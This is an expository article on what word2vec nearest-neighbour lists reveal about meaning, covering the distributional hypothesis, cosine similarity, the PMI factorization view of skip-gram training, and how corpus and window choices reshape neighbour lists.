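# What word2vec nearest neighbours capture about meaning, and where distributional similarity misleads

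## Background: word vectors, neighbour lists and the idea that context reveals meaning

Word2vec is a family of algorithms that turns each word in a large body of text into a list of numbers, called the word's vector or embedding. Tomáš Mikolov, Kai Chen, Greg Corrado, Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean developed it at Google and published it in 2013. Training runs a small neural network over the text and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of which words occur near each other. The skip-gram version predicts the surrounding words from the middle word, while the continuous bag-of-words version predicts the middle word from the surrounding words. Neither needs a dictionary or a grammar. The code is free to download, and Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, attributed the method's popularity more to its simplicity and easy access than to its accuracy.

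The commonest thing to do with word vectors is to pick a word and look up which other words have the closest ones. Church printed closeness scores for *king*, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Word | Closeness to *king* |
|---|---|
| kings | 0.71 |
| queen | 0.65 |
| monarch | 0.64 |
| prince | 0.62 |
| sultan | 0.59 |
| princess | 0.52 |
| monarchy | 0.49 |

Church was testing the analogy "man is to woman as king is to x", and the table shows some of the top answers, so it may omit other close neighbours of *king*. The words it does include relate to *king* in different ways. *Monarch* is nearly a synonym, *sultan* is another kind of ruler, *monarchy* is an institution, and *queen* is the opposite of *king* in gender but otherwise much the same.

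The word *safe* is a plainer example of opposites appearing as neighbours. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) lists *secure*, *protected*, *reliable*, *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *hazardous* among the words near it. Someone who knew every English word except *safe* could tell from this list that the word has to do with danger, but not whether it meant the presence or absence of danger.

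### The distributional hypothesis

Such lists are based on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This idea is decades older than word2vec. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, illustrates it with the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet", which *cat* and *dog* fill equally well.

The American linguist Zellig Harris gave the classic statement of the idea that context reveals meaning in *Distributional Structure* (1954). Harris defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, and an environment as the set of other elements around the word, each in its position. Harris wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". If A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, then the distributions of A and B will often differ more as well. In Harris's example, the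 environments of *oculist* and *eye-doctor* coincide more as one collects more text, while *lawyer* seldom appears where people talk about having their eyes examined. The environments of *oculist* and *eye-doctor* differ mostly in sentences about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name. Harris therefore defined synonyms as words that have almost identical environments except, chiefly, for sentences that contain both.

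This method gives a rough measure of the difference between two words, not a definition of either, because nobody can list everything a word occurs with. Harris did not claim that it could reveal a word's whole meaning. He adds in a footnote that Y. Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair, was more doubtful and thought that nobody could establish distributional correlates of differences in meaning.

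The other founding text is by the British linguist J. R. Firth, whose line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" opens many papers on word vectors. The line comes from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, where it is a remark about the word *ass*, which habitually occurs with *you silly* and *don't be such an*. Firth called this habitual co-occurrence collocation. The word *cow* typically occurs with *milk* and *milking*, while *lioness* does not, and this shows part of what *cow* means. Firth thought that grammar, sound and the speakers' social situation also contribute to meaning.

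Textbooks tend to cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette's close reading of both in *What company do words keep?* found two distinct theories that differ in many ways. One difference matters a good deal for neighbour lists. Harris's example words, *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, can replace each other, while Firth's, *cows* and *milk*, appear side by side.

How much we can conclude about meaning from a word's distribution also depends on how strong a hypothesis we accept. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, separates a weak version from a strong one. Under the weak version, a word's meaning influences the contexts in which people use it, so the contexts are evidence about the meaning. We can accept this correlation without holding any view about what goes on in a speaker's head. Under the strong version, people who meet a word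 repeatedly form an abstract representation of its contexts, and that representation makes up at least part of what the word means to them. George Miller and Walter Charles defended the strong version in 1991, and Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use is an obvious precursor.

The usual objection to the strong version is that words have to connect with things as well as with other words. Lenci grants that people probably learn *society* or *idea* largely from language, but thinks it unlikely that anyone learns *dog* or *walk* without some experience of dogs and walking. He also reports some supporting evidence from work with Marco Baroni, in which distributional models had clear difficulty recovering the parts of objects and their typical colours, such as the yellow of a banana. Presumably writers rarely mention that bananas are yellow. Boleda still considers the link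 between words and the world unresolved, even for recent models that handle images.

Reading a neighbour list requires only the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, but that version supports correspondingly few conclusions about meaning. Sahlgren, in *The distributional hypothesis*, calls the hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation", because it doesn't specify which differences in meaning go with differences in distribution. For example, *safe* and *unsafe* have opposite meanings, but their vectors are close.

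### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow starting from the zero point of a graph. Word2vec vectors typically have 300 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Here are three with invented values:

- oculist = (3, 4)
- eye-doctor = (4, 3)
- lawyer = (5, 0)

The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For *oculist* and *eye-doctor* it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of a vector comes from Pythagoras: √(3² + 4²) = 5 for *oculist*, and the other two also have length 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

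cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

That gives 24 / 25 = 0.96 for *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, and 15 / 25 = 0.60 for *oculist* and *lawyer*. The neighbour list of *oculist* in this three-word vocabulary is the other two words sorted from highest score to lowest, *eye-doctor* and then *lawyer*.

Because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths, only their directions affect the score. Doubling *lawyer* to (10, 0) leaves its score at 0.60. Vectors pointing the same way have a cosine of 1, perpendicular vectors 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions −1. Opposite directions don't correspond to opposite meanings, so antonyms don't score near −1, as the list for *safe* shows.

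In older methods, each number in a word's vector had a plain interpretation. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2005) describes vectors in which each dimension corresponds to one word of the vocabulary, and the number records whether, or how strongly, the target word occurs with it. These numbers are never negative, so the cosine between two such vectors ranges from 0 to 1. The individual numbers in a word2vec vector have no ready interpretation of this kind, which is a large part of why people rely on neighbours. The easiest way to describe in words where a vector points is to name other words whose vectors point nearly the same way.

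The procedure for a real model is the same as in the toy example, only longer. A program computes the cosine between the chosen word and every other word in the vocabulary (Church worked with about 300,000), sorts the results and prints the top ten or so. It fills the list even if the last entries are only remotely similar to the chosen word. The scores also mean little by themselves. Mohammad and Hirst point out that a score of 0.7 does not show that a pair is more related than average, only that it ranks above a pair with a score of 0.6.

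### Kinds of neighbour

Linguists have names for most of the relations that turn up in a neighbour list.

| Relation | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | a word with the same or nearly the same meaning | *eye-doctor* for *oculist* |
| Antonym | a word with the opposite meaning | *cold* for *hot* |
| Hypernym | the name of a more general category | *mammal* for *cat* |
| Co-hyponym | another member of the same category | *dog* for *cat* |
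| Topical associate | a word from the same subject or situation that could not replace the given word | *scalpel* for *surgeon* |

Several of them appear among the neighbours of *snow* in *Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes* (2022). The paper's neighbours come from GloVe, a method that builds word vectors from counts of words occurring together. *Rain* and *sleet* are co-hyponyms of *snow*, *weather* is roughly a hypernym, and *winter* is a topical associate. Four of the ten neighbours, *snowy*, *snows*, *snowing* and a capitalised *Snow*, are essentially the same word. The neighbours of *sleigh* include the expected *sled* and *reindeer*, but also *trundle* and *headboard*, presumably because a sleigh bed is a kind of bed.

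A word's co-hyponyms can easily rank above its hypernym in a neighbour list. *Network Features Based Co-hyponymy Detection* (2018), which drew its contexts from Google Books, notes that *cat* shares more contexts with *dog* than with *mammal*, even though a dictionary would begin its definition of *cat* with the hypernym. This is to be expected, since people write about feeding and stroking cats and dogs, but rarely call the animal a mammal when they do.

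A coarser distinction, between similar and related words, cuts across these types. Similar words, such as *cup* and *mug*, name the same kind of thing, while related words, such as *cup* and *coffee*, belong to the same situation. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2006) treats similarity as a special case of relatedness, so *doctor* and *surgeon* are both similar and related, while *surgeon* and *scalpel* are only related.

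Researchers disagree about whether antonyms are similar. Mohammad and Hirst (2006) count them as similar, with *dark* and *bright* as their example, which is defensible because both words describe the same property. The scoring guide in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) gives *hot* and *cold* a similarity of only 0.10 and a relatedness of 0.35. It also scores similarity and relatedness separately, so that *big* and *large* are high on similarity and low on relatedness, which would make no sense if similarity were a special case of relatedness. A claim that a set of vectors "captures similarity" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition is meant, since a model that puts *cold* next to *hot* does well by the 2006 definition but badly by the 2026 one.

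Sahlgren makes the contrast between Harris's examples and Firth's more exact, using the sentence "the wolf is hungry". *Thirsty* could replace *hungry* in it, so those two words have what linguists call a paradigmatic relation. *Wolf* and *hungry* occur in it together, which is a syntagmatic relation. Sahlgren argues that a model built from records of which words occur together will contain syntagmatic relations, while one built from records of which words share neighbours will contain paradigmatic ones. Closeness in word2vec mainly reflects shared neighbours, so two words can have nearly parallel vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence.

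In practice, a word2vec neighbour list also includes words that could not replace the given one. Mohammad and Hirst explain why with *doctor* and *operate*. One is a noun and the other a verb, so neither can replace the other, but *patient*, *scalpel* and *surgery* occur around both, and a method that simply collects nearby words will score the pair as close. A stricter method counts a shared context word only when it has the same grammatical relation to both words. *Doctor* and *nurse* then still score as close, but *doctor* and *operate* do not. This method still has trouble with *homeless* and *drunk*, which describe different conditions but apply to many of the same nouns.

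Standard word2vec ignores grammatical relations, so its neighbour lists include words that are associated with the target word but do not share its meaning. *Synonym Detection Using Syntactic Dependency And Neural Embeddings* (2022) reports that *beverage* was the nearest neighbour of the verb *drink* in vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. *Beverage* names what one drinks, so it is related to the verb, but it is a synonym only for the noun. Word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, so the list does not separate the two uses.

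### From words to directions in a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also starts from vectors. It splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Boleda describes these token embeddings as similar to word embeddings and effectively the model's lexicon. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position using the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. *Mouse* has a single vector in word2vec, but its activations in a language model can differ depending on whether the mouse is an animal or a computer accessory. The unembedding matrix, applied at the end, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the last activation,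 and a higher score makes the token more probable as the next piece of text.

Researchers who study the inside of these models look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations that seem to represent some content, such as a topic or a tone. Their methods produce each direction as a list of numbers, often several thousand, with no name attached. The unembedding matrix offers a quick way to look for a name. Researchers treat the direction as if it were a last activation, compute a score for every token, and read the tokens with the highest scores. Methods of this general kind are called lenses. The result looks much like a word2vec neighbour list, with an unknown direction in place of the known word. Anyone who looks up *king* in word2vec already knows what a king is, and can see that *monarchy* is an associate and *monarch* nearly a synonym. Readers hardly notice they are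 making this check, and they can't make it for an unnamed direction. If the direction's top words are *secure*, *protected*, *dangerous* and *hazardous*, the list doesn't settle whether to label it "safety" or "danger".

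## What word2vec training puts into a word's vector

A neighbour list is made by comparing vectors, so what it can show about a word depends on what training has put into them. In word2vec, a word's vector is, to a good approximation, a compressed record of which other words occur around that word more often than chance would predict.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec relevant here, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. It trains the vectors to predict whether a pair of words came from the text or the program made it up.

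### Real pairs and random pairs

The program moves through the text one word at a time. When it reaches *hot* in the sentence "she ran the hot tap", with a window of two words on either side, it produces the pairs (*hot*, *ran*), (*hot*, *the*) and (*hot*, *tap*). The second word in each pair is a context of the first.

Before forming any pairs, the program removes some words from the text. Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a billion words of news, which left a vocabulary of 692,000 words. They also deleted most occurrences of very common words. Each occurrence is deleted with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of around 0.00001, so a word that accounts for 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. They reasoned that seeing *France* near *Paris* is much more useful than seeing *France*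 near *the*, because nearly every word occurs near *the*. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out that deleting these occurrences also makes the same window reach further across the original sentence, which makes the resulting similarities more topical.

The window also varies in size. If the maximum is five, the program picks a size from one to five at random for each word, so the window always includes adjacent words but includes a word five places away only one time in five.

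For every real pair, the program then makes k random pairs by keeping the first word and drawing a new context from the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw contexts in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, because this worked best in their tests, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. The program treats all the random pairs as false, even though a few also occur in the text.

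Without random pairs, the training would be useless. Goldberg and Levy show that the program could score perfectly by giving every word the same long vector, because all the dot products would be large and every pair would look real.

### What one update does

Each word has a word vector, used when it is the first member of a pair, and a context vector, used when it is the second. The earlier literature gives no reason for having two, but Goldberg and Levy offer one. *Dog* rarely occurs near *dog*, so that pair should get a low score. If *dog* had only one vector, the score would be that vector's dot product with itself, which is its squared length and can't be negative. After training, people usually keep only the word vectors, so a neighbour list compares word vectors with each other.

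For a word vector w and a context vector c, the model's probability that the pair is real is

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive one gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(w · c) − [log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)]

where c belongs to the real context and n₁ to nₖ belong to the random ones. The loss is small when the real pair has a high dot product and the random pairs have low ones.

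Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the resulting update. Let the error e be the model's probability minus the right answer, which is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. Let η be the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. Then:

- each context vector c becomes c − η e w
- the word vector w becomes w − η × (the sum of e c over the real context and the random ones)

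Suppose *hot* has the word vector (1, 0), its real context *tap* has the context vector (0, 1), and the single random context, *parliament*, has the context vector (1, 0). The dot product of *hot* with *tap* is 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. Its dot product with *parliament* is 1, so the probability and the error are both 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, *hot* moves to (0.93, 0.05), *tap* to (0.05, 1) and *parliament* to (0.93, 0). The dot product of *hot* with *tap* rises from 0 to 0.10, and its dot product with *parliament* falls from 1 to 0.86.

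If the model already gives a pair about the right probability, the error is close to 0 and the vectors hardly move. Rong compares training to having strings between each vector and its neighbours, which drag it back and forth until the positions settle.

A sentence that contains both *hot* and *cold* moves the word vector of *hot* towards the context vector of *cold*, which is separate from the word vector of *cold*. The two word vectors approach each other only indirectly, when training moves both towards the same context vectors. This makes it plausible that words with similar contexts end up close, but Goldberg and Levy called the argument "very hand-wavy" and wrote that they "don't really know" why the method produces good vectors.

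### The best dot product for each pair

Levy and Goldberg gave a much more precise account later that year in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They worked out what value each dot product would reach if it could be optimized independently of the others.

Consider one word w and one context c. Write #(w, c) for the number of times they form a real pair, #(w) and #(c) for the number of real pairs that contain each of them, and |D| for the number of real pairs altogether. The program makes k random pairs for each of the #(w) real ones. If it draws contexts in proportion to their plain frequency, a share #(c)/|D| of those will contain c. So over the whole of training the pair comes up

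- n = #(w, c) times as a real pair, and
- m = k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times, on average, as a random pair.

Let x be the dot product w · c. The part of the total loss that depends on x is

−n log σ(x) − m log σ(−x)

Setting its derivative to zero gives n σ(−x) = m σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this means that eˣ = n/m, and therefore

x = log(n/m) = log( #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ) − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. The result is usually written

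w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, derive the same result in a way that is perhaps easier to remember. The best probability for a pair is the fraction of its appearances that are real, n/(n + m), and the log odds of that fraction are PMI − log k.

Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought PMI into language processing in 1990, and researchers had since been filling tables with PMI values, with one row for each word and one column for each context. So word2vec approximates a familiar kind of table, though it is described in neural-network terms. Drawing random contexts in proportion to their frequency raised to the 3/4 power changes the formula only slightly, by requiring an adjusted frequency for c.

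The formula gives minus infinity for pairs that never occur, because that is the logarithm of 0. During training, such a pair comes up only as a random pair, and every update lowers its dot product further. Most cells of a real table are for pairs that never occur. The usual fix is positive PMI, which replaces negative and undefined values with 0. Levy and Goldberg defend it by arguing that people easily associate *snow* with *Canada* but would struggle to name *desert* as a word that doesn't go with it. They admit an exception for grammar, since verbs are similar partly because they rarely follow words like *the*. *Why So Down?* (2019) observes that positive PMI works well in practice, but that it remains unclear what the discarded negative values would have added.

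### A worked example

Here is an invented table of how often four words occur with four contexts:

| | weather | tap | burn | cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| cold | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| scalding | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each word occurs 20 times, which makes 80 pairs in total, and 20 of them involve *weather*. By chance alone, *hot* and *weather* would meet 20 × 20 / 80 = 5 times. They actually meet 8 times, which is 1.6 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 1.6 = 0.68. (Base 2 is customary for PMI, and the choice of base has no effect on cosines.) Doing the same for every cell, and setting negative and undefined values to zero, gives:

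| | weather | tap | burn | cup | Cosine with *hot* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cold | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| scalding | 0 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.13 |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Cold* is by far the nearest neighbour of *hot*, even though it is its opposite and *scalding* is nearly a synonym. In this table, *hot* and *cold* both occur with *weather*, but *scalding* does not.

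The *burn* column shows the effect of using PMI. *Hot* occurs with *burn* four times, which is also the count expected by chance (20 × 16 / 80 = 4), so the PMI is 0 and this shared context adds nothing to the similarity between *hot* and *scalding*. With raw counts, the cosine with *hot* would have been 0.92 for *cold* and 0.65 for *scalding*.

These cosines compare rows of PMI values, not trained vectors. The table also leaves out the log k term, which is equivalent to setting k to 1. With k = 2, the shift would be log₂ 2 = 1, and every value in the *hot* row would fall below zero, leaving no positive values to compare. In real tables, individual contexts are far rarer, so PMI can be much higher and stay positive after a larger shift. Even so, Levy and Goldberg found that tables of positive values tended to do worse at a high k, and suspected that the shift was removing too much information.

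### What a few hundred dimensions keep

Levy and Goldberg's formula assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to reach its best value. Their table, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words and as many contexts. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't match every cell in a table that size, so training can only approximate the best values. Landgraf and Bellay show that training weights the error on each pair in proportion to n + m, the number of times the pair comes up. Common pairs therefore get a closer fit than rare ones.

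Levy and Goldberg measured how far the compromise falls short of the best possible value of the training objective. With k = 5, trained 100-dimensional vectors missed it by 39% and 1,000-dimensional vectors by 7%, while a table of positive PMI values, shifted by log k, came within 0.0001%. The table matched human similarity ratings slightly better than the 1,000-dimensional vectors on one test, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.64, but it got only 47% of a set of grammatical analogies right (*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*), against 62% for the vectors. Fitting PMI more closely evidently doesn't guarantee better vectors, so it matters which compressed version of the table training produces.

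The 2014 result doesn't settle this. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) credits Melamud and Goldberger with an explicit formula for the criterion that word2vec optimises, but the formula doesn't describe the vectors that satisfy that criterion. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to compress a table, finds the compressed version with the smallest total squared error. It works badly on raw PMI because it mostly fits the hugely negative values of pairs that hardly ever occur.

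Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close approximation of word2vec. They made three main simplifications:

- Each word has a single vector, which serves as both word vector and context vector.
- A simpler formula replaces the logarithms in the loss. Apart from constants, a real pair contributes x²/4 − x and a random pair x²/4 + x, where x is again the dot product. These are the first terms of the Taylor series around zero. They are quadratic in x and therefore quartic in the numbers inside the vectors, hence the name "quartic approximation".
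- They choose weights so that the real and random appearances of a pair add up to the same total for every pair. Common pairs then no longer count for more than rare ones.

With these changes the best dot product takes only a line of algebra. If a pair has weight a as a real pair and b as a random pair, its loss is (a + b)x²/4 − (a − b)x, which is smallest when x = (a − b) / ½(a + b). Karkada and colleagues call the table of these values M*. With equal weights on the real and random appearances, its entry for words i and j is

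M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M* is the first minus the second, divided by their average. For ordinary pairs it is very close to PMI. Two words that occur together 1.6 times as often as chance have an M* of 0.46 and a PMI, in natural logarithms, of 0.47. The two measures differ at the extremes, because M* always lies between −2 and 2. Two words that never occur together have an M* of −2 instead of a PMI of minus infinity, so the pair can't dominate the squared error.

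Let W be the table of word vectors, with one row per word and d columns, so that WWᵀ contains the dot product of every word with every other. Karkada and colleagues' factorization theorem starts by rewriting the whole loss as

loss = (g/4) ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where g is the common total weight and the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. Training now amounts to making the dot products match M* with the least squared error, a problem with a known solution:

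W = V_d Λ_d^(1/2)

V_d contains the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, and Λ_d contains those eigenvalues, which the theorem requires to be nonnegative. In the researchers' data, about 4,800 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were nonnegative, and they needed only 200. Each eigenvector of M* has one number for every word in the vocabulary. You can think of it as a pattern across the whole co-occurrence table, with the eigenvalue measuring the pattern's strength. A word's vector is the list of its numbers in the d strongest patterns, each multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue.

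The solution is unique only up to a rotation. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't change the loss. This is one reason a single number in a word2vec vector is hard to interpret, while the cosine between two vectors is easier to interpret.

### Topics come first

Karkada and colleagues also found that if the vectors start out very small, training learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first, until every dimension is used. The variance of the vectors along each direction stays nearly flat for a while, then grows quickly and levels off. A direction takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) to appear, where λ is its eigenvalue and s² is the initial variance along it. With s² = 0.001, a direction with eigenvalue 10 appears after 0.9 units of time, and one with eigenvalue 1 after 6.9. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as using vectors with fewer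 dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive a similar order for a simplified model that predicts the next word, which is closer to how language models train.

To see what the patterns were about, Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 dimensions, and looked up the words closest to each direction. Some of them were:

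| Direction | Closest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson |
| 2 | government, council, national, established |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed, naval |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, laid |

The researchers interpreted the top three directions as biography, government and geography, which are all common topics on Wikipedia. A collection of recipes or court judgments would presumably produce different topics. By direction 100, there is no obvious topic.

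This matters for neighbour lists because the top directions also have the largest eigenvalues, so they tend to contribute a lot to cosine similarity. Two words from the same subject therefore have a good deal in common, whether or not one could replace the other. Finer distinctions depend on weaker directions, which vectors with very few dimensions leave out. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes the same point, that each increase in the number of dimensions adds finer structure from the co-occurrence table.

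### How close the approximation is to word2vec

Karkada and colleagues compared five sets of vectors on three benchmarks. The Google analogy test consists of questions like "man is to woman as king is to x". The other two, MEN and WordSim353, contain word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, and the score is the correlation between the human ranking and the model's.

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
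|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Trained on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Computed directly from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Computed from positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Computed from raw PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The approximation scores within three percentage points of word2vec on analogies, and positive PMI scores far lower. But on the two similarity tests, which are closer to what a neighbour list does, positive PMI does about as well as the other methods, so those scores alone don't show which table word2vec compresses. Comparing the directions gives better evidence. Those from the approximate loss closely match word2vec's, with some changes of order, and those from positive PMI match less well.

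The theorem doesn't fully match word2vec as people normally use it. The comparison used one random pair for each real pair, fewer than Mikolov and colleagues recommend, and the small vocabulary excluded almost half of the analogy pairs. Drawing random contexts in proportion to word frequency raised to the 3/4 power treats the two members of a pair differently, which the theorem doesn't allow. Karkada and colleagues also tested the quartic formula and the chosen weights separately on a smaller collection of text. The quartic formula hardly changed the course of learning, while the weights caused the clean one-at-a-time steps. In ordinary word2vec, the steps overlap slightly.

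### Why words that never meet can still be close

The table for *hot* and *cold* has no column for either word, so their cosine depends on the context words they share, not on whether the two ever appear together.

If word and context vectors are separate, we can prove this for two words that have exactly the same PMI with every context. Call their vectors a and b. If the dot products reach their best values, then a · c = b · c for every context vector c, so (a − b) · c = 0. When the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so a = b. Harris's *oculist* and *eye-doctor* come close to this case, even if no writer ever uses both in one sentence. When two words' PMI rows are only similar, their trained vectors will usually be similar too, but the cosine of the vectors won't exactly equal the cosine of the rows.

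Older methods show the same effect. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of which words occur in which paragraphs. As the collection of French text grew, the words for *flour* and *cake* became more similar without ever appearing in the same paragraph, because each occurred with words that linked them.

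Karkada and colleagues' single-vector version makes it harder to explain why *oculist* and *eye-doctor* get similar vectors even if they never occur together. The dot product of their vectors should match their entry in M*, which is −2 in that case. With as many dimensions as words, the fit could reproduce that entry, and the two vectors would end up far apart. With only a few hundred dimensions for the whole vocabulary, the model can't fit that one entry separately, so each word's vector ends up roughly where its co-occurrences with other words place it.

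Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested this with the months of the year. In vectors from Wikipedia the months form a circle in calendar order, and how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are. The researchers erased all the month–month entries from M* and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out *May*, presumably because it is also a verb), and their dot products closely matched the erased entries. The information came from other words, such as *ski*, which occurs more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach*, which occurs more with *August*. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from *one*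 to *seventeen* did not help.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, similarly explain why *king* − *man* + *woman* still lands near *queen* after every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart is removed from the data. In their model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, which affect all of its co-occurrences, so deleting a few pairs barely changes the strongest patterns. This robustness also limits what a neighbour list can reveal, because a compressed vector will probably not show that two particular words systematically appear together less often than expected.

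## How the choice of text, window and similarity measure changes the list

The user largely determines the co-occurrence table by choosing the text and the window, then decides which vectors to compare and how to compare them. Any of these choices can change which words appear at the top of a neighbour list.

### The text

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, looked up *marijuana* in GloVe vectors from three collections. These were the top seven neighbours in each:

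| Text | Nearest words to *marijuana* |
|---|---|
| *New York Times* sports pages | cocaine, procedures, smoking, testing, addiction, purposes, steroid |
| Reddit's AskScience forum | cannabis, smoking, smoke, tobacco, thc, drug, weed |
| Opinions of a US federal appeals court | cocaine, heroin, kilograms, crack, distribute, drugs, grams |

Sports reporters presumably mention marijuana mostly when an athlete fails a drug test, and appeals judges when someone has been caught selling it. Only the forum's list contains synonyms. Each list fairly describes its own texts, but none describes what the word means in English generally. Antoniak and Mimno point out that word vectors measure the properties of a particular collection, which someone selected and which may have gaps.

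The toy table for *hot* shows how a change in the text works its way into the list. Suppose we add some writing about drinks, in which *hot* occurs with *cup* 12 times, and leave every other count alone. The positive PMI values become:

| | weather | tap | burn | cup | Cosine with *hot* | Cosine before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| cold | 1.46 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
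| coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| scalding | 0 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

*Coffee*, a topical associate, has overtaken *scalding*, a near-synonym. The rise of *coffee* is unsurprising, but *scalding* falls to zero even though its own counts haven't changed and *hot* still occurs with *tap* eight times. This happens because *hot* is now more common. It accounts for 32 of the 92 pairs and *tap* for 24, so we would expect 32 × 24 / 92 = 8.3 co-occurrences by chance. The actual count of eight is slightly lower, so the PMI turns negative and positive PMI replaces it with zero. A neighbour can therefore disappear because of text that doesn't contain it.

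If the training text is unsuitable, a word's neighbours usually come from a single subject. In vectors trained on the sports pages, for example, the ten nearest neighbours of *marijuana* included *suspensions*. With vectors that someone else trained, it helps to look up a few words with several senses, such as *pitch* or *cell*, and see which sense dominates.

### The window

Widening the window also adds pairs to the table, many of them between words related only by topic. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained skip-gram on English Wikipedia with a window of five words on each side, a window of two, and grammatical contexts instead of a window.

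To get grammatical contexts, a program parses each sentence and pairs each word only with the words directly linked to it, along with the type of link. "Dependency-Based Word Embeddings" (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) gives the example "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a window of two, the contexts of *discovers* are *Australian*, *scientist*, *star* and *with*. Parsing removes *Australian*, which modifies *scientist*, and adds *telescope*, which is outside the window. The window also gives *scientist* and *star* a shared context, *discovers*, which pulls their vectors together. In the parsed version, *scientist* has the context "subject of *discovers*" and *star* has "object of *discovers*".

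Here are the five nearest neighbours of two words under each setting:

| Contexts | *hogwarts* | *florida* |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 5 | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | gainesville, fla, jacksonville, tampa, lauderdale |
| Window of 2 | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe, blandings, collinwood | fla, alabama, gainesville, tallahassee, texas |
| Grammatical | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield | texas, louisiana, georgia, california, carolina |

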